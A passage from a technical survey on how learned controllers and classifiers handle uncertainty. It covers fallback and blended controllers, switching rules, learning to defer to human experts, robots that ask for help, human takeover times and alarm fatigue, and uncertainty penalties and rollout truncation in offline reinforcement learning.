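*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same idea to a simulated local electricity grid, where a reinforcement-learning agent controls generators, batteries and transformers. Several networks each predict a distribution of future rewards for the agent's next action. The epistemic signal measures how far these distributions lie from their average, and the aleatoric signal is their average variance. For example, if two networks predict mean rewards of −10 and −20, both with a standard deviation of 3, the epistemic signal is 25 and the aleatoric signal is 9.

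When the epistemic signal reaches a threshold, an optimisation program takes over and calculates the cheapest settings that satisfy the grid's limits for the current hour. To set the threshold, Zhang collected simulated cases in which the agent did much worse than a reference controller and chose a value that would catch 90% of them. On new test days with unusual conditions, the fallback took over at least once on 75.8% of days and removed 94.0% of the excess penalty for violating the grid's limits in the critical cases. With a threshold that would catch 80% of the bad cases, it took over on 61.5% of days and removed 88.0% of the excess penalty.

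If the fallback removes the excess cost wherever it takes over, part of the reduction comes simply from how often it is used. Using it on a random 75.8% of days would remove about 76% of the cost, so the signal's choice of days accounts for roughly 18 percentage points of the reduction at the first threshold and 26 at the second.

The epistemic signal was much better than the other detectors at identifying harmful cases. Detectors based on distance or density in the agent's features flagged unusual days almost as well as ensembles of different sizes, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 compared with 0.97 to 0.99. But their correlation with the excess violation cost was only about 0.1 or less, compared with 0.46 for the epistemic signal.

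Some test conditions involved falsified sensor readings. A fallback that uses the same readings as the agent can fail in the same way, and detecting the attack does not help unless the fallback has another source of information.

### Blending two controllers

Bayesian Controller Fusion mixes the learned controller with a hand-written one and never switches completely. It treats each controller's command as a bell curve and multiplies the two curves. The mean of the result is a weighted average of the two commands, in which the learned controller has the weight

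w = σ_backup² / (σ_base² + σ_backup²)

where σ_base is the learned controller's uncertainty, estimated from an ensemble, and σ_backup is a fixed value that the engineers choose. Suppose the learned controller wants to steer 10 degrees to the left with σ = 2, and the backup wants to go straight with σ = 4. The weight w is 0.8 and the robot steers 8 degrees. If the learned controller's uncertainty rises to 8, w falls to 0.2 and the robot steers only 2 degrees.

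The command changes smoothly, but a wrong command still gets through if the ensemble agrees on it. At σ = 1, the learned controller has 94% of the weight. The backup's safety proof also does not apply to the mixture. Jäger and colleagues point out that conflicting commands can cancel each other out or hold the machine at a point that neither controller was aiming for. To prove a mixture safe, engineers may have to bring in the backup earlier than a hard switch would.

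### Chattering and minimum dwell time

A controller with a single threshold can switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering. If the threshold is 0.50 and the signal reads 0.49, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.51, the controller switches at every step. This wears out motors and can make the machine unstable.

Two controllers that are each stable alone can become unstable when a machine alternates between them. Suppose a machine has two errors, x and y. At each step, controller A changes x to 2y and y to 0, while controller B changes y to 2x and x to 0. Either controller alone removes both errors in two steps. But if the machine starts at x = 1 and y = 0 and alternates between the controllers, beginning with B, the error grows to 2, 4, 8 and so on.

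The usual remedy is a minimum dwell time, the time a machine must stay with one controller before it may switch again. Two steps are enough in this example. Calculating the dwell time normally requires the machine's equations. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) estimates it from data for systems whose equations are linear but unknown. The paper compares the problem to changing a patient's medicine, where switching before a drug has had time to work can make the patient's condition unstable.

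In a Simplex system, the minimum dwell time should apply only to the backup controller, because applying it to the advanced controller too could delay an urgent switch.

Hysteresis is another remedy. It uses two thresholds, so the backup might take over when the signal exceeds 0.50 and hand back only when it falls below 0.30. Engineers can also smooth the signal over time. Li, in *RSCA*, uses ensemble disagreement to shift control from a fast policy to a slower planner, and updates the planner's share by

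new share = 0.9 × old share + 0.1 × target

where the target is close to 1 when disagreement is high and close to 0 when it is low. Li reports that this reduced chattering by 96% in noisy simulations but delayed switching by 5 to 10 steps. The formula gives a similar delay: if the target jumps from 0 to 1, the planner's share passes one half after seven steps. The cost in failures is unclear, because Li gives it as about 3 percentage points in one place and 20 in another. For the car in the braking example, seven extra checks would take 3.5 seconds, in which it would travel at least 70 metres.

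### When to switch back

Returning control to the learned controller too early can restart the problem. Suppose a robot enters an unfamiliar room, the learned controller becomes uncertain, and the backup drives the robot back into the corridor. The uncertainty falls, the learned controller takes over, and the robot enters the room again. Hysteresis does not prevent this, because the uncertainty is low in the corridor. The system also needs a record of failed attempts or a rule that keeps the backup in control after several of them.

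Physical triggers allow a more precise rule for returning control. Jäger and colleagues return control only when the robot is well inside a region where the backup is certain to reduce its error. They varied the required depth from the region's edge to 80% of a limit on an energy-like measure of the error, and found no consistent effect. In Black-Box Simplex, the advanced controller regains control as soon as the monitor can verify a new plan that starts with its command. This makes full use of the advanced controller, but the proof covers only safety and does not rule out frequent switching.

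An adaptive main controller learns from its errors after a change, and the errors may grow before they shrink. A monitor that latches, switching permanently at the first violation, can therefore shut out a controller that would have recovered. Shojaei described such a case in 2026 and proposed giving the controller a fixed time to recover, called a recovery deadline.

Suppose a robot arm should stay within 2 centimetres of its path. It picks up an unexpectedly heavy object, and its error rises to 3 centimetres before adaptation brings it below 1 centimetre after four seconds. A monitor with a fixed 2-centimetre limit would switch to the backup controller at once, while one with a five-second deadline would let the arm finish adapting. The deadline is safe only if the monitor also has a hard limit on the error. If the backup can recover from errors of up to 6 centimetres, it has to take over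 before the error reaches 6 centimetres, even if the deadline hasn't passed.

The backup can also have a deadline. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) designs backups that must return a machine to its normal operating region within a set time while staying inside a larger safe region. If the deadline restarted at every step, a backup could remain one second from recovery indefinitely. *SCRAMPPI* (2026), a planner that keeps an emergency manoeuvre available, therefore counts down the remaining time from the moment the recovery begins.

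## Handing the decision to a person

A person can deal with situations that nobody programmed a backup controller to handle, but people make mistakes, get tired and need time to respond. So a controller should estimate how well the person is likely to do before handing over a decision.

### Learning to defer

As with escalating to a stronger model, low confidence alone does not show that deferring to a person will help. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that a system makes the fewest errors if it defers only when

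P(person is right | x) ≥ P(model is right | x)

where x is the input. Chow's rule looks only at the model's probability, because it assumes that every rejection costs the same.

Suppose some of a hospital's X-rays are too blurred for anyone to read well, while others are sharp but show a finding that the radiologist identifies more reliably than the model does. One system defers to the radiologist whenever the model's confidence is below 80%, and another decides whether to defer by comparing the model with the radiologist.

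| X-ray | Model is right | Radiologist is right | Confidence threshold | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 55% | 50% | Defer | Keep |
| Sharp | 90% | 98% | Keep | Defer |

With 100 X-rays of each kind, the confidence threshold leads to 60 errors and the comparison to 47. The model alone would make 55 errors and the radiologist alone 52, so deferring on low confidence is worse than giving every X-ray to either one.

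To estimate the person's accuracy, engineers need records of that person's decisions on inputs with known answers. Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to the classifier and train it with the loss

−log q_y − [person was right] · log q_defer

where q_y is the output for the correct class y, q_defer is the output for deferring, and the bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. All the outputs add up to 1. At the minimum of this loss, each class output equals that class's probability divided by 1 + P(person is right), and the defer output equals P(person is right) divided by the same number. Choosing the largest output therefore applies the rule. For the sharp X-rays, the best class gets 0.90/1.98 = 0.45 and deferring gets 0.98/1.98 = 0.49.

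Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets a simple model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe data with a large group that the expert classifies perfectly and a smaller group whose classes a straight line can separate. A linear classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and probably fits neither. If the system sends the large group to the expert, the classifier only has to fit the small one. However, the proof that this loss leads to the best rule assumes the model can be any function. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that when engineers restrict the model to a limited class, losses of this type can miss a model in that class that would give an error-free system when combined with the expert.

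### A robot that asks for help

Sometimes only the person knows the right answer, because the instruction was ambiguous. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, which lets a robot planned by a language model ask what the user meant. It works as follows:

1. The language model suggests four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
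2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and someone tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal one 0.35, the robot asks which to use. If the model gives the metal bowl 0.90, the robot puts it in the microwave without asking.

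Ren and colleagues use conformal prediction on 400 examples to set the cut-off, so that the set includes the right action at a chosen rate. In a task with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. They therefore treat a whole task as one example and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with a "simple set" method, which adds up the model's own probabilities, without calibration, until they reach a chosen total. They tuned that total so that both methods would plan equally well.

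| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simple set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In the kitchen, KnowNo met its target for correct plans but not for completed tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly, that it can carry out the plan, and that the person always answers correctly. If the person chose wrongly 5% of the time, a robot that asks in 67% of tasks could fail in a further 3.4% of them.

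KnowNo asks for help more often when its language model is weaker. With GPT-3.5, which favoured the last options on the list regardless of their content, it still planned correctly 87% of the time in the kitchen tasks, but it would have asked for help in 86% of them.

Later methods are designed to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to produce smaller prediction sets. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) first has the model list what the user might have meant and how likely each meaning is, which also lowered the rate of requests. With several robots, *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) has them replan in a different order and asks a person only if that fails. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) limits both the error rate and the rate of requests,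 though a weak model may have no setting that meets both limits.

### Asking before irreversible harm

KnowNo needs examples from the kind of situation the robot will meet. Another line of research is about whether an agent can learn in an unknown environment where a single mistake may be permanent. It cannot do so without help. If one untried action leads to lasting success and another to lasting disaster, the agent cannot tell them apart without trying them. The controllers that adjust their caution after each loss do not solve this, because they have to fail before they become more careful. The agent needs a mentor, meaning a person or trusted program that can show it what to do.

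In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and updates those probabilities as it observes more. It selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among them. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new action earns 0.9 in the first two and 0 in the third, while a familiar action earns 0.5 in all three. With β = 0.8, the agent selects only the first two models and tries the new action. With β = 0.95, it selects all three and stays with the familiar one.

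The agent sometimes asks the mentor when the mentor might do much better than this worst-case estimate, and always when every plan has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that the agent is unlikely ever to cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has told it which events are bad. For every such event, the agent can imagine a world that is identical to the real one until the event happens and yields no reward afterwards. The evidence cannot rule out this world before the event, so a sufficiently cautious agent keeps taking it into account. The chance that the agent causes the event without the mentor is at most

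(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the probability that the agent first gave to the true model of the world, and c is how probable the imagined world was relative to the true one. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, β has to be 99.99999% to bring this limit down to 1%.

The true world also has to be among the models the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter can make this plausible by including an enormous range of models, but then nobody can compute the agent's decisions. Their performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long learning takes. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a similar safety result for an agent that can choose among several mentors, and leaves a computable version to future work.

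In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace the models of the world with a measure of similarity between situations. They define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, minus the agent's. They first prove that asking the mentor on a shrinking share of steps is not enough in general. The environment can have so many unrelated regions that the agent must guess in most of them, and in the worst case its regret approaches 1 even if the mentor never fails.

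The problem becomes solvable if the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent then works as follows:

1. A learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent finds the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance to that situation is above a threshold, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

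It also queries the mentor at random times so that the learning algorithm keeps improving. The proof assumes that copying the mentor's action from a situation at distance d raises the risk of catastrophe by at most L · d, for a constant L. With L = 0.5 and a distance threshold of 0.01, a wrong action adds at most half a percentage point of risk. The learning algorithm limits the number of wrong actions, and the threshold limits the harm from each. If the engineer sets the threshold to suit the length of the run, both the total regret and the share of steps with a query approach zero as runs get longer.

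Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that also have to earn rewards. An agent that falls into a trap is charged for everything the mentor would have gone on to earn. The main weakness is how slowly the number of questions falls. If n numbers describe a situation, the limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to

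T^(−1/(2n+2))

where T is the number of steps. Leaving out constants, this is about 3% after a million steps if n = 1, but 53% if n = 10. With n = 10, it would take 10²² steps to reach 10%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce this greatly.

The similarity measure is also doubtful. The agent has to measure distances perfectly, and those distances have to reflect danger. Two spots on an X-ray that measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres should count as far apart if the risk of cancer jumps at 3. Features that a network learned for another task can miss such differences. In one case, they failed to show a classifier trained on cats that dogs were unfamiliar.

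When no mentor is available, the agent can choose not to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) shows that such an agent can still learn from only slightly unfamiliar situations, but not if every situation is far from anything it knows.

### Taking over in time

These proofs assume that the mentor answers at once. In 2017, Eriksson and Stanton measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. When the drivers had been watching the road, they took between 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6. When they had been reading a newspaper, the median was 6.1 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 180 metres in 6.1 seconds and more than 770 metres in 26.

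Drivers can have their hands on the wheel without being fully in control. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers' steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize after they took over.

Earlier warnings help only if the car can detect the problem early enough. Suppose its sensors can detect an obstacle 200 metres away and the car needs 56 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. That leaves 144 metres, or 4.8 seconds, for the driver to respond, which is less than the median response time for a driver who is reading. The car therefore needs to be able to stop safely by itself. The 2020 United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires this. In ordinary cases, the driver has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins stopping by itself.

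### Low vigilance and false alarms

People who watch a reliable system have little to do, and they can miss the rare moment when they need to step in. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman crossing the road. US investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before. The operator had been looking at a phone for much of the drive. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, so it could not act as a backup.

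People are more likely to miss rare things, even when they are actively searching for them. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people looking for an object in cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airport security services counter this by inserting images of weapons into real luggage scans, which keeps screeners alert and shows which of them miss the inserted images. Cameras that check where a driver is looking serve a similar purpose in cars.

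False alarms make people more likely to ignore real ones. Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from patient monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days in 2013. Of the 12,671 arrhythmia alarms they checked, 89% were false. Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are real.

People can therefore respond to more real dangers when the detector is less sensitive. The detector in the earlier example raised 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones. If an operator responds to 5% of alarms and cannot tell which are real, about 5 of the 95 real dangers get a response. If a stricter threshold produced 60 true alarms and 60 false ones, and the operator responded to half of them, about 30 real dangers would get a response. Engineers should choose the threshold by how many dangers people actually deal with. A limit on the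 rate of requests, like the one for robots, helps keep that number up.

### Clinicians who receive deferred cases

A system that defers a case can also influence the person's answer. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The system can avoid this influence by hiding its suggestion until the radiologist has recorded an answer.

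Dividing cases by risk can still work well in clinics. In the Swedish MASAI trial of 80,000 women, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. In results published in 2023, this approach required 44% fewer readings than standard double reading and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test a system that decides some cases alone.

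Fatigue can make a person less accurate than a model they would outperform when rested. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. At those rates, false alarms per 1,000 healthy women would rise from 173 to 283. In the X-ray example, if the radiologist's accuracy on sharp images fell from 98% to 87%, the model should keep those images.

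Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session and updates its estimate from that person's recent results. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each day and over the week. The system's average AUROC for detecting 14 findings was 0.836, compared with 0.792 for ordinary learning to defer. They exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain with real radiologists could be smaller. In a separate test on everyday photographs, they replayed three people's real answers, and accuracy rose by 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could have been chance.

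The system learns whether the person was right only on cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect when a break has helped. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also warn that the model takes over more cases when it rates the person as unreliable, which reduces human oversight if the model is wrong. They recommend that experts always be able to override it.

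## Penalising and cutting short extrapolation in training and planning

Backup controllers and human experts take over after a model has proposed something, but extrapolation can do damage earlier, while an agent is still learning or planning. The agent compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimated value, which is often an overestimate. Engineers can lower the estimates for unfamiliar options, keep the agent away from them, or stop simulating the future once the model becomes unreliable.

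### How the search finds overestimated actions

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards, and cannot try new actions. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 5, and the agent's estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 8.1, so choosing the highest introduces a bias. If the agent also has a familiar action that it correctly values at 6, it still picks an untried one 97.5% of the time. With a hundred untried actions, the highest estimate averages 10.

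An agent that could act would take the action, receive 5 and correct its estimate. Offline, the error stays and spreads. Most methods learn values with the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where Q is the estimated value of an action, r the reward, s′ the next state, a′ the action the agent would now take there, and γ a discount factor slightly below 1. The data may not contain a′ in that state, so the agent may be learning from an extrapolated value. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that the error at each step includes γ times the error at the next. If every step adds an error of 1 and γ is 0.99, the total can reach 100.

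One remedy is to keep the agent close to the actions in the data, but Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out in *MOPO* that this may exclude the best behaviour, because the data may come from a mediocre controller or a different task. They instead train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state and reward, and let the agent practise in rollouts, the sequences of future steps that the model generates.

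A search can also exploit errors in a dynamics model. Suppose a planner uses the straight line from the braking example to find the highest speed at which a car can stop within 40 metres. The line gives 36.9 metres per second, but the correct answer is 25.3. At 36.9 metres per second, the car needs 85 metres to stop.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Yu and colleagues replace the reward in the rollouts with

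r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u estimates the dynamics model's error and λ is the caution parameter.

Suppose a robot can turn into a familiar corridor or an unmapped one. In the familiar corridor, the model predicts a reward of 1 for each of ten steps, with no uncertainty. In the unmapped corridor, it predicts a reward of 1 for the first step, with u = 3, and then 2 for each of nine steps through a well-mapped room with no uncertainty. Ignoring the discount, the familiar corridor scores 10 and the unmapped one scores 19 − 3λ. At λ = 2 the unmapped corridor scores 13, so the robot takes it. At λ = 4 it scores 7, so the robot takes the familiar one. The two corridors score the same at λ = 3, where the robot's choice reverses.

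*MOReL* (2020), which appeared at the same time, uses a hard threshold instead. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it treats a state and action as an unknown pair if the ensemble members' predictions for them differ by more than the threshold. The rollout then moves to a state called HALT, which the agent can never leave, and receives a large negative reward. With a threshold of 2, the robot would never enter the unmapped corridor, however good the room beyond it. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in a gradual penalty because it lets the agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground.

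Their proof compares two returns, where a return is the discounted sum of rewards. If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, the penalised return in the model is never higher than the real return. An agent that maximises the penalised return therefore raises a guaranteed minimum. Its real return is at least

η(π) − 2λ · ε(π)

for every policy π, where η(π) is that policy's real return and ε(π) is the discounted sum of u over the steps it takes in the model. One λε comes from the penalty on π and the other from the model's possible error about π. The policy that collected the data should have a small ε, so the agent should do at least about as well.

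The λ in this proof can be impractically large. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the most general version sets λ to 99. An error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities would then reduce the reward for a step by 0.99, when the maximum reward is 1. Yu and colleagues therefore choose λ by hand. A deployed controller can adjust λ after each loss, but an offline agent observes no losses while it trains.

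They also replace u with the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts. This substitute has no guarantee, and it rises with ordinary randomness as well as with uncertainty about the model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), later methods of this type usually measure disagreement between the members instead.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. The tasks involve simulated robots that run or hop, and scores are scaled so that random actions score about 0 and an expert scores 100. MOPO averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for the same algorithm without the penalty, and did better on 11 of the 12 datasets. On the other, a hopping robot with partly expert data, MOPO scored 23.7, the unpenalised version scored 56.0 and simple imitation of the data scored 111.9.

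MOPO did best on tasks that required behaviour outside the recorded data. In one task, it was given recordings of a robot running and had to learn to make the robot jump while running. The best recorded attempt scored 1,809 points on the new task. MOPO scored 4,017, and the version without the penalty scored 2,971.

Engineers can also apply the penalty to values instead of rewards. Zhang and colleagues average two value estimates and subtract β times half the difference between them. If the estimates are 10 and 6 and β is 1, the result is 8 − 2 = 6, the lower of the two. Their agent then shifts its action slightly to raise this cautious estimate.

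### Staying within the data for a whole journey

An action that is common in the training data can lead to a state where every available action is rare. Suppose a drone's training data contain many fast flights over open ground but few near trees. Flying fast has a density of 0.5 in the data, but one second later, near the trees, no available manoeuvre has a density above 0.01. Flying slowly has a density of 0.1 and always leaves a manoeuvre with at least that density. A controller that requires a density of at least 0.05 at each step would allow the fast flight and then have no acceptable next action.

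A Lyapunov density model looks ahead to prevent this. *Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) combines a density model with a Lyapunov function, a tool that engineers use to prove that a machine stays within a region. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, explains the calculation. It starts with G(s, a) = −log P(s, a), where P is the density of the data, and then repeats the update

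G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) }

until G stops changing. The result measures the lowest density that the machine will have to pass through if it chooses as well as possible from then on. For the drone, G is 4.6 for flying fast and 2.3 for flying slowly. A density limit of 0.05 corresponds to 3.0, so the controller rejects the fast flight at once.

This is the Simplex architecture's idea of recoverable states, with familiar data as the region to stay in. Familiarity does not guarantee safety, since a dataset can contain many crashes. The limit also needs tuning. In Kang's hopping robot example, a loose limit let the controller exploit the model's errors and the robot fell over, while a strict limit made it stand still.

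The Lyapunov density model is learned, so it can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Kang reports that the model's guarantee weakens as its errors grow, but that the model still performed better than a single-step density limit on several tasks.

### Ending rollouts when the model becomes uncertain

Small errors grow when a dynamics model predicts from its own predictions. If each step multiplies the error by 1.2, an error of 1 millimetre becomes 6 millimetres after 10 steps and 9 metres after 50. Many methods therefore keep every rollout to the same short length, even where the model is accurate enough to predict further or too inaccurate to predict that far.

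Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, introduced MACURA, which decides at every step whether to continue. Unlike the offline methods, it is for agents that still collect real data and use rollouts to need less of it. It works as follows:

1. Several networks each predict a bell curve for the next state.
2. The system measures the difference between every pair of curves with a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which takes account of both their centres and their widths, and averages the results.
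3. It compares this average with a threshold κ. If the average is below κ, it stores the step and continues.
4. Otherwise it discards the step and ends the rollout. It also stops after 10 steps in any case.

The system sets κ by taking the 95th percentile of the uncertainty on the first steps of many rollouts, averaging it over all rounds so far and multiplying it by a constant. On most simulated robot tasks, MACURA learned faster than two earlier rollout methods. It often ended with better results than an agent trained without a dynamics model.

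The self-adjusting threshold κ mattered. On a simulated humanoid, fixed thresholds of 150 and 300 made learning unstable at different stages, because the agent needs more precise predictions as it improves. But κ is set relative to the model's current uncertainty, so with a multiplier of 1, roughly 95% of first steps pass however poor the model is.

A very strict threshold also made learning unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the rollouts covered too few situations, so the agent's value estimates overfitted to those few. They avoid a reward penalty because it could discourage an agent from visiting places where new data would improve the model. Some agents even receive a bonus for uncertain actions.

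MACURA judges each step separately, so many small errors can add up unnoticed. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this with Infoprop. The usual rollout picks a random ensemble member at each step, so disagreement between members enters the simulation as if it were real randomness. Infoprop treats each prediction as a noisy message about the true next state and estimates that state from it. For a single number with aleatoric variance a and epistemic variance e, the variance that remains is

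ae / (a + e)

With a = 4, the remaining uncertainty is 0.8 if e = 1 and 2 if e = 4. If the members agree exactly, e is 0 and so is the remaining uncertainty. Infoprop converts the remaining uncertainty into an entropy called information loss.

A rollout ends when the loss at one step exceeds the 99th percentile of losses on real data, or when the running total exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile. If the 1st percentile is 0.02 bits, for example, the limit on the total is 2 bits. A rollout that loses 0.05 bits per step reaches this limit after 40 steps, even if no single step exceeds the per-step limit.

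On a hopping robot, Infoprop produced rollouts of up to 100 steps that stayed closer to the real data than MACURA's, which stop at 10. Agents trained with Infoprop matched or outperformed MACURA's on several tasks. On the humanoid, however, learning was unstable, probably because the value networks overfitted to the data. More accurate rollouts therefore did not always produce a better agent. Infoprop also assumes that the ensemble's average is right, which is false if all members share an error, as the three braking lines did.

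### A fixed threshold for training the dynamics model

In September 2026, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz applied the same idea in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, but they cut rollouts short while training the dynamics model rather than the agent. Early in training, long forecasts are mostly wrong, so learning from them wastes computation.

They measure uncertainty as the variance between the predictions of five output heads on a shared network. After a warm-up, they fix the threshold at the typical uncertainty two steps ahead, which was 0.0808 for data from a simulated four-legged robot. Each forecast runs for at least 4 steps, then stops when the uncertainty reaches the threshold or after 32 steps. Forecasts get longer as the model improves, without a preset schedule.

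The table shows results for the four-legged robot. The last row is for Zymla and colleagues' version of the model from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which used a MOPO-style penalty to train agents for real robots.

| Training forecasts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Total forecast steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, up to 32 steps | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |
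| Always 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Earlier robot model | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |

The adaptive method used 72% fewer steps than the fixed length of 32. But a fixed length of 8 saved 66%, so most of the saving came from shorter forecasts and did not require an uncertainty signal. The signal's benefit shows in the 160-step forecasts, where the adaptive method had the lowest error.

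A frozen threshold failed in MACURA but may work here because the dataset does not change during training. The uncertainty estimate still needs careful tuning. When Zymla and colleagues estimated uncertainty by randomly switching off units in one network, the method clearly adapted only when they switched off 80% of them.

### Why short rollouts can cause overestimation

According to the theory behind MOPO and similar methods, their failures come from errors in the dynamics model, so a perfect model should remove the need for a penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator. The uncertainty penalty fell to zero, as it should, but the agent performed much worse. The score of a leading method fell from 87.7 to 7.2 on one dataset for a walking robot, and by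 at least 31% on six of nine datasets.

The cause was the fixed rollout length. Suppose rollouts last five steps and a doorway is exactly five steps from the nearest recorded state. The doorway then appears only as the last state of a rollout. The agent uses the doorway's value to update the value of the previous state, but it never tries an action from the doorway, so errors in the doorway's value go uncorrected. The agent selects the doorways whose values are most overestimated, and the error spreads to earlier states.

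Sims and colleagues checked this in a small simulated world. Correcting the values of such "edge-of-reach" states, which made up only 0.4% of the states the agent visited, solved the problem. In practice the correct values are unknown, so Sims and colleagues train an ensemble of value estimates and use the lowest estimate. With the true simulator, this method scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets.

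Penalties on model uncertainty therefore seem to work partly by accident, because uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. This side effect disappears as dynamics models improve, so an engineer who relies on it could get a worse agent by improving the model.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine truncation with a penalty for disagreement about values. Their dynamics model gives each possible next state an energy, which is low for plausible states. The rollout ends if even the lowest-energy candidate has a high energy. The penalty is λ times the standard deviation of the next state's value across the ensemble. If two ensemble members disagree about which side of a crack a robot's foot will land on, but both outcomes are worth 50, there is no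 penalty. If one outcome is worth 50 and the other 20, the penalty is 15λ.

### The case against pessimism

An agent that always avoids unfamiliar actions cannot discover that one of them is better. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the dataset contains only plays of that machine, so the ensemble's uncertainty about the second is about ten times as large. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent plays the first machine forever, whatever the second one pays.

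They instead treat the ensemble as a set of possible worlds and train an agent with a memory to do well on average across them. Such an agent tries the second machine a few times and then settles on the better one. Suppose the second machine is equally likely to pay out 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent tries it ten times before deciding. Over 100 plays, it wins about 90 times in the good case and 46 in the bad one, compared with 50 for the cautious agent in both. This advantage depends on being able to recover from a bad play, so the cautious agent would be the better choice if one bad play could destroy the machine.

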